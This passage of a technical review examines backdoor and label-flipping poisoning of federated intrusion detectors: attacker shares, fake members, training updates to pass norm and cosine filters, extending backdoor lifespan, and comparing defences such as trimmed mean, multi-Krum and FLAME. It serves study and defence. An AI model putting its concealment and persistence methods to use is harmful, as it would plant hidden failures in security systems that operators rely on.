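TTL worked well as a trigger in the *Active Paths* study, but that study used a value higher than any in its data. Merzouk and colleagues used the highest value already in theirs, so honest members may have held many correctly labelled attacks with the same value, which would have weakened the trigger. The results for network services support this explanation. Six services, including SSH and SNMP, each appeared in only 4 to 30 attack flows and made stronger triggers than the others, which each appeared in 423 to 18,299.

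Poisoning accounts for only about 36 percentage points of the best result, because more than 64% of attacks with the CON value added passed as benign even when the detector was unpoisoned. The researchers report this comparison only for CON, so the other success rates may also include attacks that would have passed without poisoning.

The strongest triggers are also hard to use in practice. Merzouk points out that the state, service and protocol fields depend on one another and on the type of attack, so changing one may make the traffic inconsistent or stop the attack from working. The later tests used dload, the most effective numerical feature. It measures how fast the destination sends data back, so an attacker controls it only partly.

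An attacker can make up for weak trigger features by combining several. The single dishonest member reached an attack success rate of 38% with one of the weakest features and 99% with six weak features. Accuracy on ordinary traffic also rose slightly, from 79.3% to 81.4%, probably because the model could tell the more distinctive pattern apart from normal flows.

### The share matters more than the number

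With dload as the trigger, Merzouk and colleagues then tested federations of 10 to 500 members, with up to 200 dishonest ones.

| Dishonest members | ASR with 20 members | ASR with 500 members |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.9 ± 7.0% | 65.0 ± 2.5% |
| 20% | 96.1 ± 8.4% | 99.97 ± 0.07% |
| 30% or more | Above 99% | Above 99% |

Two attackers out of 20 did about as well as 50 out of 500, which is also 10%. FedAvg's weighting implies this when members have equal weight and the attackers send similar updates. The result applies to federations in which every member takes part in every round, as in this test.

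With one dishonest member out of ten, poisoning lowered average accuracy from 83.2% to 81.0%. With 40% dishonest members, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points in a federation of ten and by 6.2 in one of 500. The attackers seem to have altered all of their records, which would have left them with no correctly labelled attacks to train on. The two oilfield sites altered only half of their attack records and did less damage to clean performance.

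Such a loss of accuracy can be harder to notice in a small federation. With ten members, accuracy without an attack varied by 2.4 points between runs, about as much as one attacker lowered it. With 500 members, it varied by only 0.3 points. Merzouk expects a careful attacker to decide how much accuracy loss to accept and then use as many dishonest members as that limit allows.

The ASR also varied during training. It started high because the untrained model missed many attacks even without poisoning. It then fell over the first 20 rounds, rose until about round 40, levelled off, and usually rose again after round 60. An attacker would therefore do worst around round 20 and best near the end. This pattern probably applies only to a detector trained from scratch, since one already in service wouldn't start by missing most attacks.

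The study's main weakness is its small amount of training data. A federation of ten members trained on just 820 flows, while the smallest oilfield site alone had more than 6,000.

### From one attacker to four

Tusar and Sazid also varied the number of attackers in a ten-member federation with unevenly divided data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They used a trigger of magnitude 1 and repeated each test with six random seeds. Under FedAvg, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 0.84 with one attacker, 0.94 with two, and 0.99 with three or four.

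The first attacker therefore accounted for most of the effect, but these averages hide large differences between runs. In another of their tests, FedAvg had the same average of 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Five runs near 0.95 and one near 0.25 would produce about that spread. A single attacker among ten members may therefore succeed almost completely in most federations and largely fail in others.

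The dataset made an even bigger difference. With no defence, a trigger of magnitude 5 and at most two attackers out of ten, the ASR was 0.95 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 0.999 on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 and 0.33 on NF-ToN-IoT. Tusar and Sazid attribute the low ASR on NF-ToN-IoT to a weak classifier rather than resistance to the attack.

### Ten companies or thousands of homes

Controlling 10% of a federation takes one dishonest member if it consists of ten companies, but 500 break-ins if it consists of 5,000 home gateways. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, similarly reports that a lone attacker has a clearer effect in a small federation, because averaging offsets the effect in a large one.

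*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most research assumes the attacker controls far too many members. Earlier studies of attacks that degrade a model's overall performance had typically assumed 20% to 50%. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper considers 0.1% a practical upper limit for data poisoning, or five gateways in a federation of 5,000, and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires full control of the device.

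These limits are based on the attacker's costs. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their software, or could rent or build a botnet. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Someone able to control 10% or more of the members, such as an insider at the app's maker, could probably control the aggregator as well.

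Newer work still commonly tests attackers who control a high share of the members. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tests up to 8 attackers among 20 members, and *XFED* (2026) tests shares from 1% to 30%, including in a federation of 10,000.

Large federations also sample only a few members in each round. In their largest setup, Shejwalkar and colleagues used 34,000 members, 50 per round, for 500 rounds. If 0.1% of the members are dishonest, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is

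$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%,$$

or about 24 rounds out of 500. One attacker among 50 equal members has 2% of the weight in such a round, and honest training then has about 20 rounds on average to weaken the backdoor before the next attempt. At a share of 0.01%, an attacker would take part in only two or three rounds altogether. An enlarged update can still do a lot of damage in one round if the aggregator doesn't limit its length.

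Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in federations of companies, because the members have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. In their tests of such federations, data poisoning had no effect, even under plain averaging.

However, all of these tests measured general accuracy. According to the paper, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a defended federation, although it can't reduce general accuracy even in an undefended one. The oilfield backdoor would have looked harmless in such a test because it barely changed macro-F1.

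The evidence that an attacker can succeed with a small share of members is stronger than the evidence that such a share is harmless. There is little evidence on backdoors in large federated intrusion detectors. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) tested two older backdoor attacks on text classification with 5,600 members, and the results differed only modestly between 0.1% and 1% compromised members.

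### Hacked devices and fake members cost less

The cost estimates assume that the attacker has to take over the machines that do the training. In a home federation, a hacked camera behind an honest gateway may be enough. Nokia reported a monthly infection rate of 2% for home networks, which is 20 times the 0.1% limit but still less than the share of members that the 2020 attack on DÏoT needed.

Hacked devices also weaken the argument about contracts. A company can honour its agreement, keep its training software secure and still record poisoned traffic from a hacked controller in its own plant. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave this kind of correctly labelled poison to future work.

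The attacker can also invent members. To make up a share $s$ of a federation with $N$ real members, it has to register

$$\frac{sN}{1-s}$$

fake ones. With 1,000 real members, this comes to about 111 fakes for a share of 10% and 250 for 20%. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) notes that one laptop can imitate many phones. *MPAF* (2022) was the first attack to rely on fake members alone, and it needed no real training data. With 10% fakes, it cut a shopping classifier's accuracy by 32% despite a defence.

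In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the price of taking over real members with the price of adding fake ones. They assumed that access to a hacked IoT device costs $1 and that one device in a hundred runs the software the attacker needs. Each real member therefore costs $100, while a fake one costs $1 because any hacked device can pose as one. They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real members, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to the fake members.

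The following results are for a ten-class image classifier trained by a federation with 1,000 real members. The attacker controls 20% of the federation, and the aggregator takes the median of each parameter instead of the average.

| Attacker's members | Price | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 real, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 real, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 real | $20,000 | 10.6% |

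Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so one real member and many fake ones did nearly as much damage as 200 real members, at about an eightieth of the price. The prices are assumptions, and the attack aimed to ruin the classifier rather than plant a backdoor.

Fake members might be even easier to supply with data when the target is an intrusion detector. An attacker can buy a camera, record its normal traffic, then infect it and record the malware's traffic, without taking data from any real member.

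Whether an attacker can add fake members depends on how members register. In a group of ten companies that know one another, an invented eleventh would have trouble joining. A home service that accepts any software that identifies itself as a gateway would be far more exposed than one that checks a key built into each gateway at the factory. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps fake members out.

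### Federations without a server

Some federations have no central server. Each member sends its model to its neighbours in the network and averages the models it receives from them. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) explains that poisoning then has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, so it matters which members the attacker controls. It doesn't matter when there is a server, because a poisoned update that passes the server's checks reaches every member in the same round.

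Suppose the members form a ring and each averages its own model equally with those of its two neighbours. The attacker's direct neighbours then give the poisoned model a weight of one third. Members two steps away receive a ninth of the change a round later, and those three steps away receive a twenty-seventh a round after that. With a server and ten members, everyone would receive a tenth at once. The ring therefore gives the attacker more influence over nearby members, and less over distant ones, than a server would. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor in a ring survived for only a few steps.

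They propose a score for choosing which members to compromise. If $W$ is the table of weights that members give one another, $B$ the set of attackers and $H$ the set of honest members, the score after $T$ rounds is

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}.$$

The term $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the share of member $k$'s influence that reaches member $i$ after $t$ exchanges, so the score adds up the average honest member's exposure. An attacker can calculate the score without training anything, but must know the whole network, and the network must stay the same. In experiments on six kinds of network, placements based on this score were consistently among the most damaging.

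Attackers with less information can aim for hubs, the members with many neighbours. According to *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), networks with a few large hubs are the most vulnerable, and an attacker who sees only 20% of the members can still plant a backdoor.

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* tests a serverless threat detector on 94 simulated vehicles that exchange models with whichever vehicles are nearby. When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning a tenth of its data hid 94% of the triggered attacks. In the federation, poisoning ten vehicles raised the average attack success rate (ASR) only to a little over 20%, and the attacker needed 70 vehicles to reach 90%. These figures are averages over all the vehicles, so the ASR may have been much higher for a few vehicles close to an attacker.

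The same study also tested label flipping on the best-placed vehicles, ranked by number of neighbours, size of the connected group, or time spent connected. With 47 vehicles and all their attack labels flipped, the detector probably missed 67% of attacks under the first ranking, compared with a reported 70% under the other two, so no ranking has a clear advantage. The reported figure for the first ranking is 81%, but the probabilities in that row don't add up to one, apparently because two values were swapped. The experiment didn't include a random selection of vehicles for comparison, so it can't establish how much position mattered.

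The following table lists the main results for intrusion detectors without a defence.

| Study | Members | Attackers or affected members | Entry point | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100 | 20 | Hacked devices behind honest gateways | 100% |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | 10 | 2 | Dishonest members' training data | 100% |
| Merzouk and colleagues, one trigger feature | 10 | 1 | Dishonest members' training data | 17% to 99.99% |
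| Merzouk and colleagues, dload | 20 to 500 | 10% | Dishonest members' training data | 63% to 65% |
| Merzouk and colleagues, dload | 20 to 500 | 20% | Dishonest members' training data | 96% to 99.97% |
| Tusar and Sazid | 10 | 1 | Dishonest members | 84% |
| Tusar and Sazid | 10 | 2 | Dishonest members | 94% |
| Tusar and Sazid | 10 | 3 or 4 | Dishonest members | 99% |
| *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* | 94, no server | 10 | Vehicles' training data | Just over 20% |
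| *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* | 94, no server | 70 | Vehicles' training data | 90% |

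## How well do the attacks stay hidden, and how long do they last?

A hacked device can evade the gateway's check by sending its malware slowly. The operator might still notice the poisoning in the shared detector's test scores, or the aggregator might notice it in the members' updates, but a trigger backdoor can leave both the scores and the updates almost unchanged. Researchers have measured how long backdoors survive after the attackers leave, but apparently not on network traffic.

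### What the operator's test scores show

The oilfield backdoor let practically every triggered attack through, yet Aljumaily and colleagues measured an average macro-F1 of 0.693 ± 0.011 on clean traffic, compared with 0.706 ± 0.008 without an attack. When the two dishonest sites tripled their updates, macro-F1 on clean traffic averaged 0.704, so a more forceful attack doesn't necessarily reduce clean performance further.

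An operator would have trouble recognising such a drop. The ±0.008 is a 95% confidence interval over ten runs, so single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The backdoor lowered the score by 0.013, and an operator has only one run and no unpoisoned copy to compare it with. Two older defences in the same study lowered macro-F1 by more than that, to 0.690, with no attacker present. Some of the variation comes from dividing the data differently in each run, so an operator who follows one federation over time might notice a smaller change, though new devices and new traffic would also move the score.

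Clean test traffic can't reveal the backdoor itself, however much of it there is. If a poisoned detector and a clean one classify every flow without the trigger the same way, they get the same accuracy, recall and macro-F1 on any test set that doesn't contain the trigger. The oilfield test set has about 44,600 flows. If one flow in 100,000 carried the trigger by chance, the test set would probably contain none. If it did contain one, misclassifying that flow would change accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points.

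The operator would have to guess the trigger. Three features out of 80, with ten candidate values for each, give about 82 million combinations, although the search would be shorter if part of the trigger were enough to activate the backdoor. But when Tusar and Sazid let the aggregator test members' models with the attacker's exact trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

### When recall exposes label flipping

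Targeted label flipping is easier to expose than a backdoor because it needs no trigger. The flows it hides look like any other examples of that attack, so a test set that includes the attack will show a drop in recall for that class. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues, 2025) found that flipping lowers recall mainly for the targeted classes. The effect is less visible in overall scores. *WEIDETECT* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) reports that its defence improved recall for the targeted class by up to 70%, but the shared model's F1 score by only 1% to 14%.

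For this to work, the operator needs enough correctly labelled examples of the attack and a record of how well the detector used to catch it. In the oilfield test data, losing four in ten man-in-the-middle flows would be obvious, because the clean detector caught practically all of them. Password attacks are harder to judge because the clean detector caught only 61% of them. In a test with ten such flows, it would catch about six on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so catching only four wouldn't be unusual. With 1,000 flows, a fall from 610 to 400 would be unmistakable.

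Rare attacks are the easiest to hide by flipping labels and the hardest to test for. One of Tusar and Sazid's datasets, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, has only five flows in its "Worms" class, so a single flow changes recall by at least 20 percentage points. The aggregator often can't make up for this shortage with its own test data. Busnel and Lavaur point out that when members have very different traffic, building a representative test set would require access to their data distributions.

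### What the aggregator can see in an update

Besides the norm, or length, of an update, the aggregator can check its direction. Cosine similarity compares the direction of an update $u$ with that of a reference $r$:

$$\cos(u,r) = \frac{u \cdot r}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the first of which matters for ordinary traffic and the second mostly for rarely used features. The aggregator's reference is (1, 0).

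| Update | Change to the two parameters | Norm | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical traffic | (1.0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Honest, unusual traffic | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Backdoor | (1.0, 0.3) | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Backdoor, tripled | (3.0, 0.9) | 3.13 | 0.96 |
| Training on triggered records only | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Honest update reversed and enlarged fourfold | (−4.0, 0) | 4.00 | −1.00 |

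The backdoor update is closer to the reference than the honest update from the member with unusual traffic, because the backdoor only slightly changes the direction of an otherwise ordinary training update. Tripling the update doesn't change its direction.

The same holds for a model with thousands of parameters. If the backdoor adds a change $b$ at right angles to the ordinary update $h$, the cosine similarity between the combined update and $h$ is

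$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2}}.$$

Even when $b$ is half as long as $h$, this comes to 0.89, and the update is only 12% longer than an ordinary one.

The aggregator can't require a closer match without also rejecting honest members with unusual traffic. Aljumaily and colleagues accept any update with a cosine similarity of at least −0.3, which allows an angle of up to 107 degrees from the reference. Without an attacker, this check and a limit on the norm together rejected 0.9% of honest updates. Raising the minimum to 0 increased that to 16.5% overall and about a third in the last ten of the 30 rounds. The backdoor updates passed the check at −0.3, and the ASR stayed at 1.000.

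*Hammer and Anvil* builds a general theory around this geometry. It defines a backdoor's deviation $\delta$ as the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. In the two-parameter example, if the honest average is (1, 0), $\delta$ is 0.3 for the plain backdoor and about 2.2 for the tripled one. A backdoor with a small $\delta$ passes filters that look for outliers. A larger $\delta$ makes the backdoor more conspicuous but harder to remove by further training on clean data.

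### Training an update to look honest

An attacker who knows the filter can include concealment in the training. The attacker adds a penalty to the loss for deviating from whatever the filter treats as normal:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta).$$

The first two terms keep the detector accurate and plant the backdoor, $R$ measures the deviation, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about it. Concealment may weaken the backdoor. If $b$ is now the size of the sideways step and the backdoor needs $b = 1$ for full strength, an attacker who minimises $(1-b)^2 + \lambda b^2$ ends up with

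$$b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

A $\lambda$ of 1 halves the step, and a $\lambda$ of 4 leaves a fifth of it.

This drawback arises only if the penalty applies to the backdoor itself. Tusar and Sazid penalised their adaptive attacker only for changes on clean data, so it tried to keep its model's representations of clean traffic, meaning the values in the last hidden layer, close to those of the shared model it had received. Their filter, RepGuard, runs a small clean dataset held by the aggregator, called the root set, through each member's model. It compares the resulting representations with those of a trusted model, and also checks the member model's outputs and accuracy.

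The table below gives the mean and standard deviation of the ASR over six random seeds. FLTrust is an older defence that weights updates by their cosine similarity to an update computed on the root set.

| Aggregator | Standard attacker | Attacker with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 0.84 ± 0.29 | 0.79 ± 0.26 |
| FLTrust | 0.58 ± 0.13 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| RepGuard | 0.40 ± 0.25 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |

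Looking benign didn't raise the attack success rate (ASR) against RepGuard. Tusar and Sazid conclude that matching benign representations is "in tension with embedding the backdoor". The penalty lowered the ASR by 0.12 against FLTrust, which fits this explanation.

The evidence is weak, though. The difference of 0.01 against RepGuard has a p-value of 0.90. If that comes from a paired t-test, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 either side of the difference, so concealment could have raised or lowered the ASR by that much without the test detecting it. FedAvg had no filter to evade, so that row shows the penalty's direct effect on the backdoor. It reduced the ASR by 0.04, which is small next to the spread. Varying $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 4 also made little difference, with average ASRs between 0.39 and 0.44. If the two aims conflicted more as $\lambda$ rose, the ASR should have fallen,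 unless better concealment made up for it.

The attacker may also have imitated the wrong model, because RepGuard compares members with a model trained on the root set, not with the shared model. Tusar and Sazid acknowledge that their attacker is weaker than some recent ones.

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) argues that attackers face the same dilemma: an attacker who behaves like the honest members has almost no effect, and one who doesn't gets caught. But the oilfield backdoor succeeded completely with updates that already resembled honest ones, without any penalty. On images, the adaptive attackers in *Hammer and Anvil* broke 13 defences with at most four dishonest members out of 20, although they had the unrealistic advantage of seeing every honest update in advance. Whether an attack can both stay hidden and succeed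 therefore seems to depend on what the filter measures.

### When encryption hides the updates

The aggregator can check norms and directions only if it can read each update, and members may have good reasons to prevent that. In the oilfield experiment, Aljumaily and colleagues could infer much of the mix of traffic at each site from readable updates. The class most over-represented at a site was among their top three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Whoever runs the aggregator could use the same method to learn which attacks a company suffers.

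Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. In one common version, each pair of members agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three members want to send 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 for some parameter, and the last value is poisoned. After adding and subtracting their random numbers, they might send 2.2, 3.1 and −4.1. The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 1.2. But three honest values of 0.4 would give the same sum, so the aggregator can't tell that one member's original value was unusually large.

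Hiding members' updates from a curious aggregator also hides a dishonest member's update. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason deployed federations didn't use defences that inspect individual updates. The aggregator can still test the combined model, but clean test data won't reveal the trigger.

Aljumaily and colleagues designed PVBRF-ID to recover part of the evidence. Each site splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends them to two separate servers. The servers jointly compute the update's norm and cosine similarity, and learn only whether it passed. The update stays private as long as the servers don't pool their shares, but the system can't catch a backdoor update that would pass the same checks if the servers could see it whole.

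### After the attackers leave

A backdoor fades if honest training happens to change the parameters that hold it. In the simplified model used earlier to estimate how many attackers are needed, honest training removes a fraction $r$ of the backdoor's strength each round. Once the attackers have left, a backdoor of strength $D_0$ has a strength of

$$D_t = (1-r)^t D_0$$

after $t$ rounds. If honest training removes 5% a round, half the strength is gone after about 14 rounds. If it removes nothing, the backdoor stays.

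The size of $r$ depends on the data. In image tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor planted in a single round gradually weakened. A backdoor triggered by cars in front of striped walls worked better than one triggered by green cars, probably because green cars were closer to the honest participants' photos, so training on those photos overwrote the backdoor sooner.

Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can slow this decline by choosing which parameters to change. Honest training concentrates most of its changes in a small share of the parameters. Their attack, Neurotoxin, works as follows:

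1. The attacker looks at how the shared model changed in the previous round and finds the parameters that moved most.
2. It trains the backdoor without changing those parameters.
3. Honest members continue to change mainly the parameters that the attacker avoided, so they overwrite less of the backdoor.

The Neurotoxin study measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its accuracy stayed above 50% after the attacker last participated. It used ten text and image tasks, and the aggregator limited the norm of every update. In most cases, the Neurotoxin attack made backdoors last two to five times as long. In one test on predicting the next word in Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24, while Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. When the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and Neurotoxin's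 lasted 122.

The Reddit result also shows where the simple formula fails. A steady decline that halves the backdoor's strength every 11 rounds would leave 22% of it after 24 rounds, but by then the backdoor had stopped working entirely. A model gives the attacker's chosen output only while the backdoor's effect outweighs that of everything else in the input, so the ASR can stay high for a while and then collapse.

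Later attacks may last longer still. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compared a new backdoor, with a trigger optimised during training, against older ones, including *Neurotoxin*'s. After the attackers were removed following 400 rounds of training on images, the older backdoors gradually declined, while the new one remained highly accurate. Attackers can also take part only occasionally. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, this lowered the backdoor's average peak accuracy from 77.1% to 56.7% under FedAvg but kept the attack below the detection threshold.

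No one seems to have published a measurement of how long a backdoor lasts in a federated intrusion detector after the attackers leave. In the oilfield experiment, the dishonest sites took part in all 30 rounds, and in the tests by Merzouk (2024), the attackers stayed for all 100. Researchers could measure persistence by repeating either experiment, removing the attackers halfway through, and recording the attack success rate in every later round.

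How long a backdoor lasts probably depends on the kind of poisoning. Flipped labels on a common attack should fade fastest, triggers made of extra packets should last longer, and triggers in features that honest traffic leaves empty should last longest. As with Neurotoxin, honest updates should rarely overwrite a backdoor that uses empty features, but here the advantage comes from the choice of features.

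How long an attack lasts in real time also depends on how often the federation trains. Sixty-seven rounds take more than two months at one round a day, but less than three days at one an hour. Even three days may be enough for an attacker who is ready to strike, and a hacked camera that stays infected can keep poisoning the model.

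## Which defences stop these attacks?

No defence tested on network traffic stops every attack described so far. Trimmed mean did best against the oilfield backdoor, but in another study, where half the members had no attacks in their data, it let through all the mislabelled attack traffic. Defences that compare members with a small clean dataset catch crude sabotage but often miss a backdoor with a strong trigger.

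Most defences change how the aggregator combines the updates. Others test each member's model first, screen the training traffic, or repair the finished detector.

### What the aggregator computes

Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The aggregator sorts the members' values, discards a fixed number at both ends and averages the rest. In the linear example used earlier, two attackers return 0.65 for the weight of a trigger feature, and eight honest members return zero. If the aggregator discards three values at each end, the remaining four are all zero, so their average is zero and the backdoor does not enter the global model.

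With four attackers, trimming leaves one 0.65 among the middle four values. The weight then moves a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.65 each round. In the third round it passes 0.33, the value at which the backdoor starts to work. Under FedAvg, it would pass 0.33 in the second round. The median is the extreme case of trimming and keeps only the middle value, or the average of the middle two.

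Multi-Krum judges whole updates. If there are $n$ members and the aggregator expects at most $f$ attackers, each update $u_i$ gets the score

$$K_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it. The aggregator averages the updates with the lowest scores and ignores the others. This removes isolated outliers, but a backdoor update that resembles the honest ones can get a low score too.

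*FLTrust* (2020) doesn't rely on the members to define what is normal. The aggregator computes a reference update $r$ on its root set, gives each member a trust score, and takes a weighted average:

$$s_i = \max\big(0, \cos(u_i, r)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i} \sum_i s_i\, \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i.$$

The fraction scales every update to the length of the reference, so a member gains nothing by enlarging its own. An update that points away from the reference gets a score of zero. However, in the two-parameter example from the previous section, the backdoor update scores 0.96, while the honest update from a member with unusual traffic scores only 0.80.

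Clipping leaves an update's direction alone and limits its length to $C$:

$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right).$$

### FLAME and DeepSight

In 2020, researchers found that neither clustering updates nor clipping them and adding noise stopped slow poisoning by hacked devices. They then combined improved versions of both defences in *FLAME*. Its aggregator groups updates by direction, discards those outside the majority group, clips the rest to the median length, and adds noise.

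In the FLAME study, this defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on IoT intrusion data to 0%, while the detector still accepted 99.8% of normal traffic. The tests covered 78 devices of 24 types and 13 backdoors, each for a different Mirai attack. In the main attack, constrain-and-scale, dishonest members train their updates to look normal and then enlarge them, and clipping could remove that enlargement.

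DeepSight (2022), which its developers also tried on IoT intrusion data, examines how members' models behave. *Venomancer* (2024), which presents a newer backdoor attack, describes running DeepSight with three sets of 20,000 random inputs and checking each model's output layer for unusual responses. For flow records, random inputs may have an advantage over clean test traffic because they can put large values in features that ordinary traffic leaves empty, and so activate part of a trigger that the aggregator doesn't know.

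Sameera K. M. and colleagues later found a weakness in FLAME in a test of label flipping. Three of 20 members changed the labels of one class in CIC-Darknet2020, a dataset of ordinary, Tor and VPN traffic. When they flipped half of that class, the federated model no longer recognised any of it, with FLAME or with any of four older defences. The classes are types of traffic rather than attacks, so the result doesn't overturn the 0% for Mirai, but it shows that FLAME's success depends on the kind of poisoning.

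### Trimmed mean and multi-Krum in the oilfield

The ten-site oilfield experiment provides the most detailed comparison of defences against a trigger backdoor. Aljumaily and colleagues had two sites poison the detector, with or without tripling their updates, and repeated each test with ten random divisions of the data. They set trimmed mean to discard three values at each end and multi-Krum to keep seven of the ten updates. Their own filter rejects an update that is more than 3.5 times as long as the reference or has a cosine similarity below −0.3.

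| Aggregator | Clean macro-F1 | ASR, plain backdoor | ASR, tripled backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.706 | 1.000 | Not reported |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.401 | 0.004 |
| Norm and cosine filter | 0.708 | 1.000 | 0.872 |
| Filter and clipping | 0.697 | 0.993 | 0.048 |
| Filter, clipping and noise (0.5) | 0.696 | 0.992 | 0.162 |
| Filter, clipping, noise (0.5) and aggregate limit | 0.689 | 0.411 | 0.009 |
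| Filter, clipping, noise (1) and aggregate limit | 0.680 | 0.150 | 0.002 |
| Filter, clipping, noise (2) and aggregate limit | 0.615 | 0.091 | 0.025 |

Trimmed mean probably did well for the reason given in the linear example. Only the two attackers had much reason to change the trigger features' weights, so the aggregator discarded their values as extremes. The remaining 5% may be mostly attacks that the detector would have missed anyway.

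The same rule can also discard useful knowledge, because changes from honest sites look just as extreme when only one or two of them have recorded a certain attack. This could explain why trimmed mean lowered macro-F1 by 0.016 when nobody was attacking.

Multi-Krum's average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.401 combines runs in which the backdoor worked completely with runs in which it hardly worked at all. Aljumaily and colleagues report an ASR of 1.0 in five runs and about zero in the other five. But that split would give an average of at least 0.5, and the reported average and its confidence interval (±0.369) instead fit four runs at 1.0 and six near zero. With either split, an operator couldn't know in advance whether Multi-Krum would stop the backdoor in their federation.

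The outcome may depend on which two sites are dishonest. If their traffic is typical, their updates lie close to those of the other sites and multi-Krum keeps them. Tripling the updates moves them away from the rest, which explains why multi-Krum stopped that version of the attack almost every time.

### Clipping and the limit on the aggregate

With the filter in place, clipping cut the ASR of the tripled backdoor from 0.872 to 0.048. A plain update and its tripled version point in the same direction, so they are identical once the aggregator has clipped both to the length of the reference. The plain backdoor still had an ASR of 0.993 after clipping, so clipping alone can't explain the tripled backdoor's low ASR.

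The norm test probably explains the difference. By the earlier estimate, a tripled backdoor update is about 3.7 times as long as the reference, just over the filter's limit of 3.5. The attackers would then lose many of their chances to take part, and clipping would remove the extra influence of the updates that got through. But they can avoid both problems by not enlarging their updates.

To weaken the plain backdoor, Aljumaily and colleagues had to add a limit on the combined update. If $r_k$ is the reference's change to parameter $k$, the shared model may change that parameter by at most

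$$3\,|r_k| + 0.5\,\mathrm{rms}(r)$$

in one round, where $\mathrm{rms}(r)$ is the root mean square of all the reference's changes, roughly the size of a typical one. When the root set gives no reason to change a weight, $r_k$ is close to zero and the weight can move by only half a typical change. That restricts a backdoor that relies on features the clean data hardly use.

The noise seems to do the rest. At a noise level of 1, with all ten sites accepted, its standard deviation for each parameter is a tenth of the reference's total length. The model has 2,319 parameters, so this is about 4.8 times a typical change:

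$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert / 10}{\lVert r \rVert / \sqrt{2319}} \approx 4.8.$$

The noise therefore pushes most trigger weights to the upper or lower limit each round, almost at random, and the attackers only slightly change the odds of which limit a weight reaches. More noise leaves them less influence, which fits the fall in attack success rate from 0.411 to 0.150 to 0.091. The study didn't test the limit without noise, so the separate effects of the limit and the noise are unknown.

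At a noise level of 1, about one in seven triggered attack flows still passed, and macro-F1 was about 0.03 lower than with the filter alone. Doubling the noise improved the defence slightly but lowered macro-F1 by another 0.065. Trimmed mean was more accurate and better at stopping the backdoor, but it requires access to every member's update. PVBRF-ID keeps the updates secret, using about 19 times as much communication as FedAvg.

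### What the filter is good for

The norm and cosine filter does much better against attacks that try to wreck the detector. When the two dishonest sites reversed their updates and multiplied them by four, macro-F1 was 0.696 with the filter, 0.686 with multi-Krum and 0.650 with trimmed mean, compared with 0.091 under FedAvg.

It also rejected 87% of the updates from sites that relabelled all their attack records as normal. Those sites had no correctly labelled attacks in their training data to contradict the false labels, whereas the backdoor sites left half of their attack records correctly labelled.

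An attacker who knows the filter's limits can keep its updates just inside them. When three of ten clients did this, macro-F1 was 0.571 with the filter, 0.641 with the filter and clipping, and 0.046 with FedAvg. Multi-Krum scored higher, at 0.693, but the comparison favours it because the attackers designed their updates to pass the filter, not multi-Krum.

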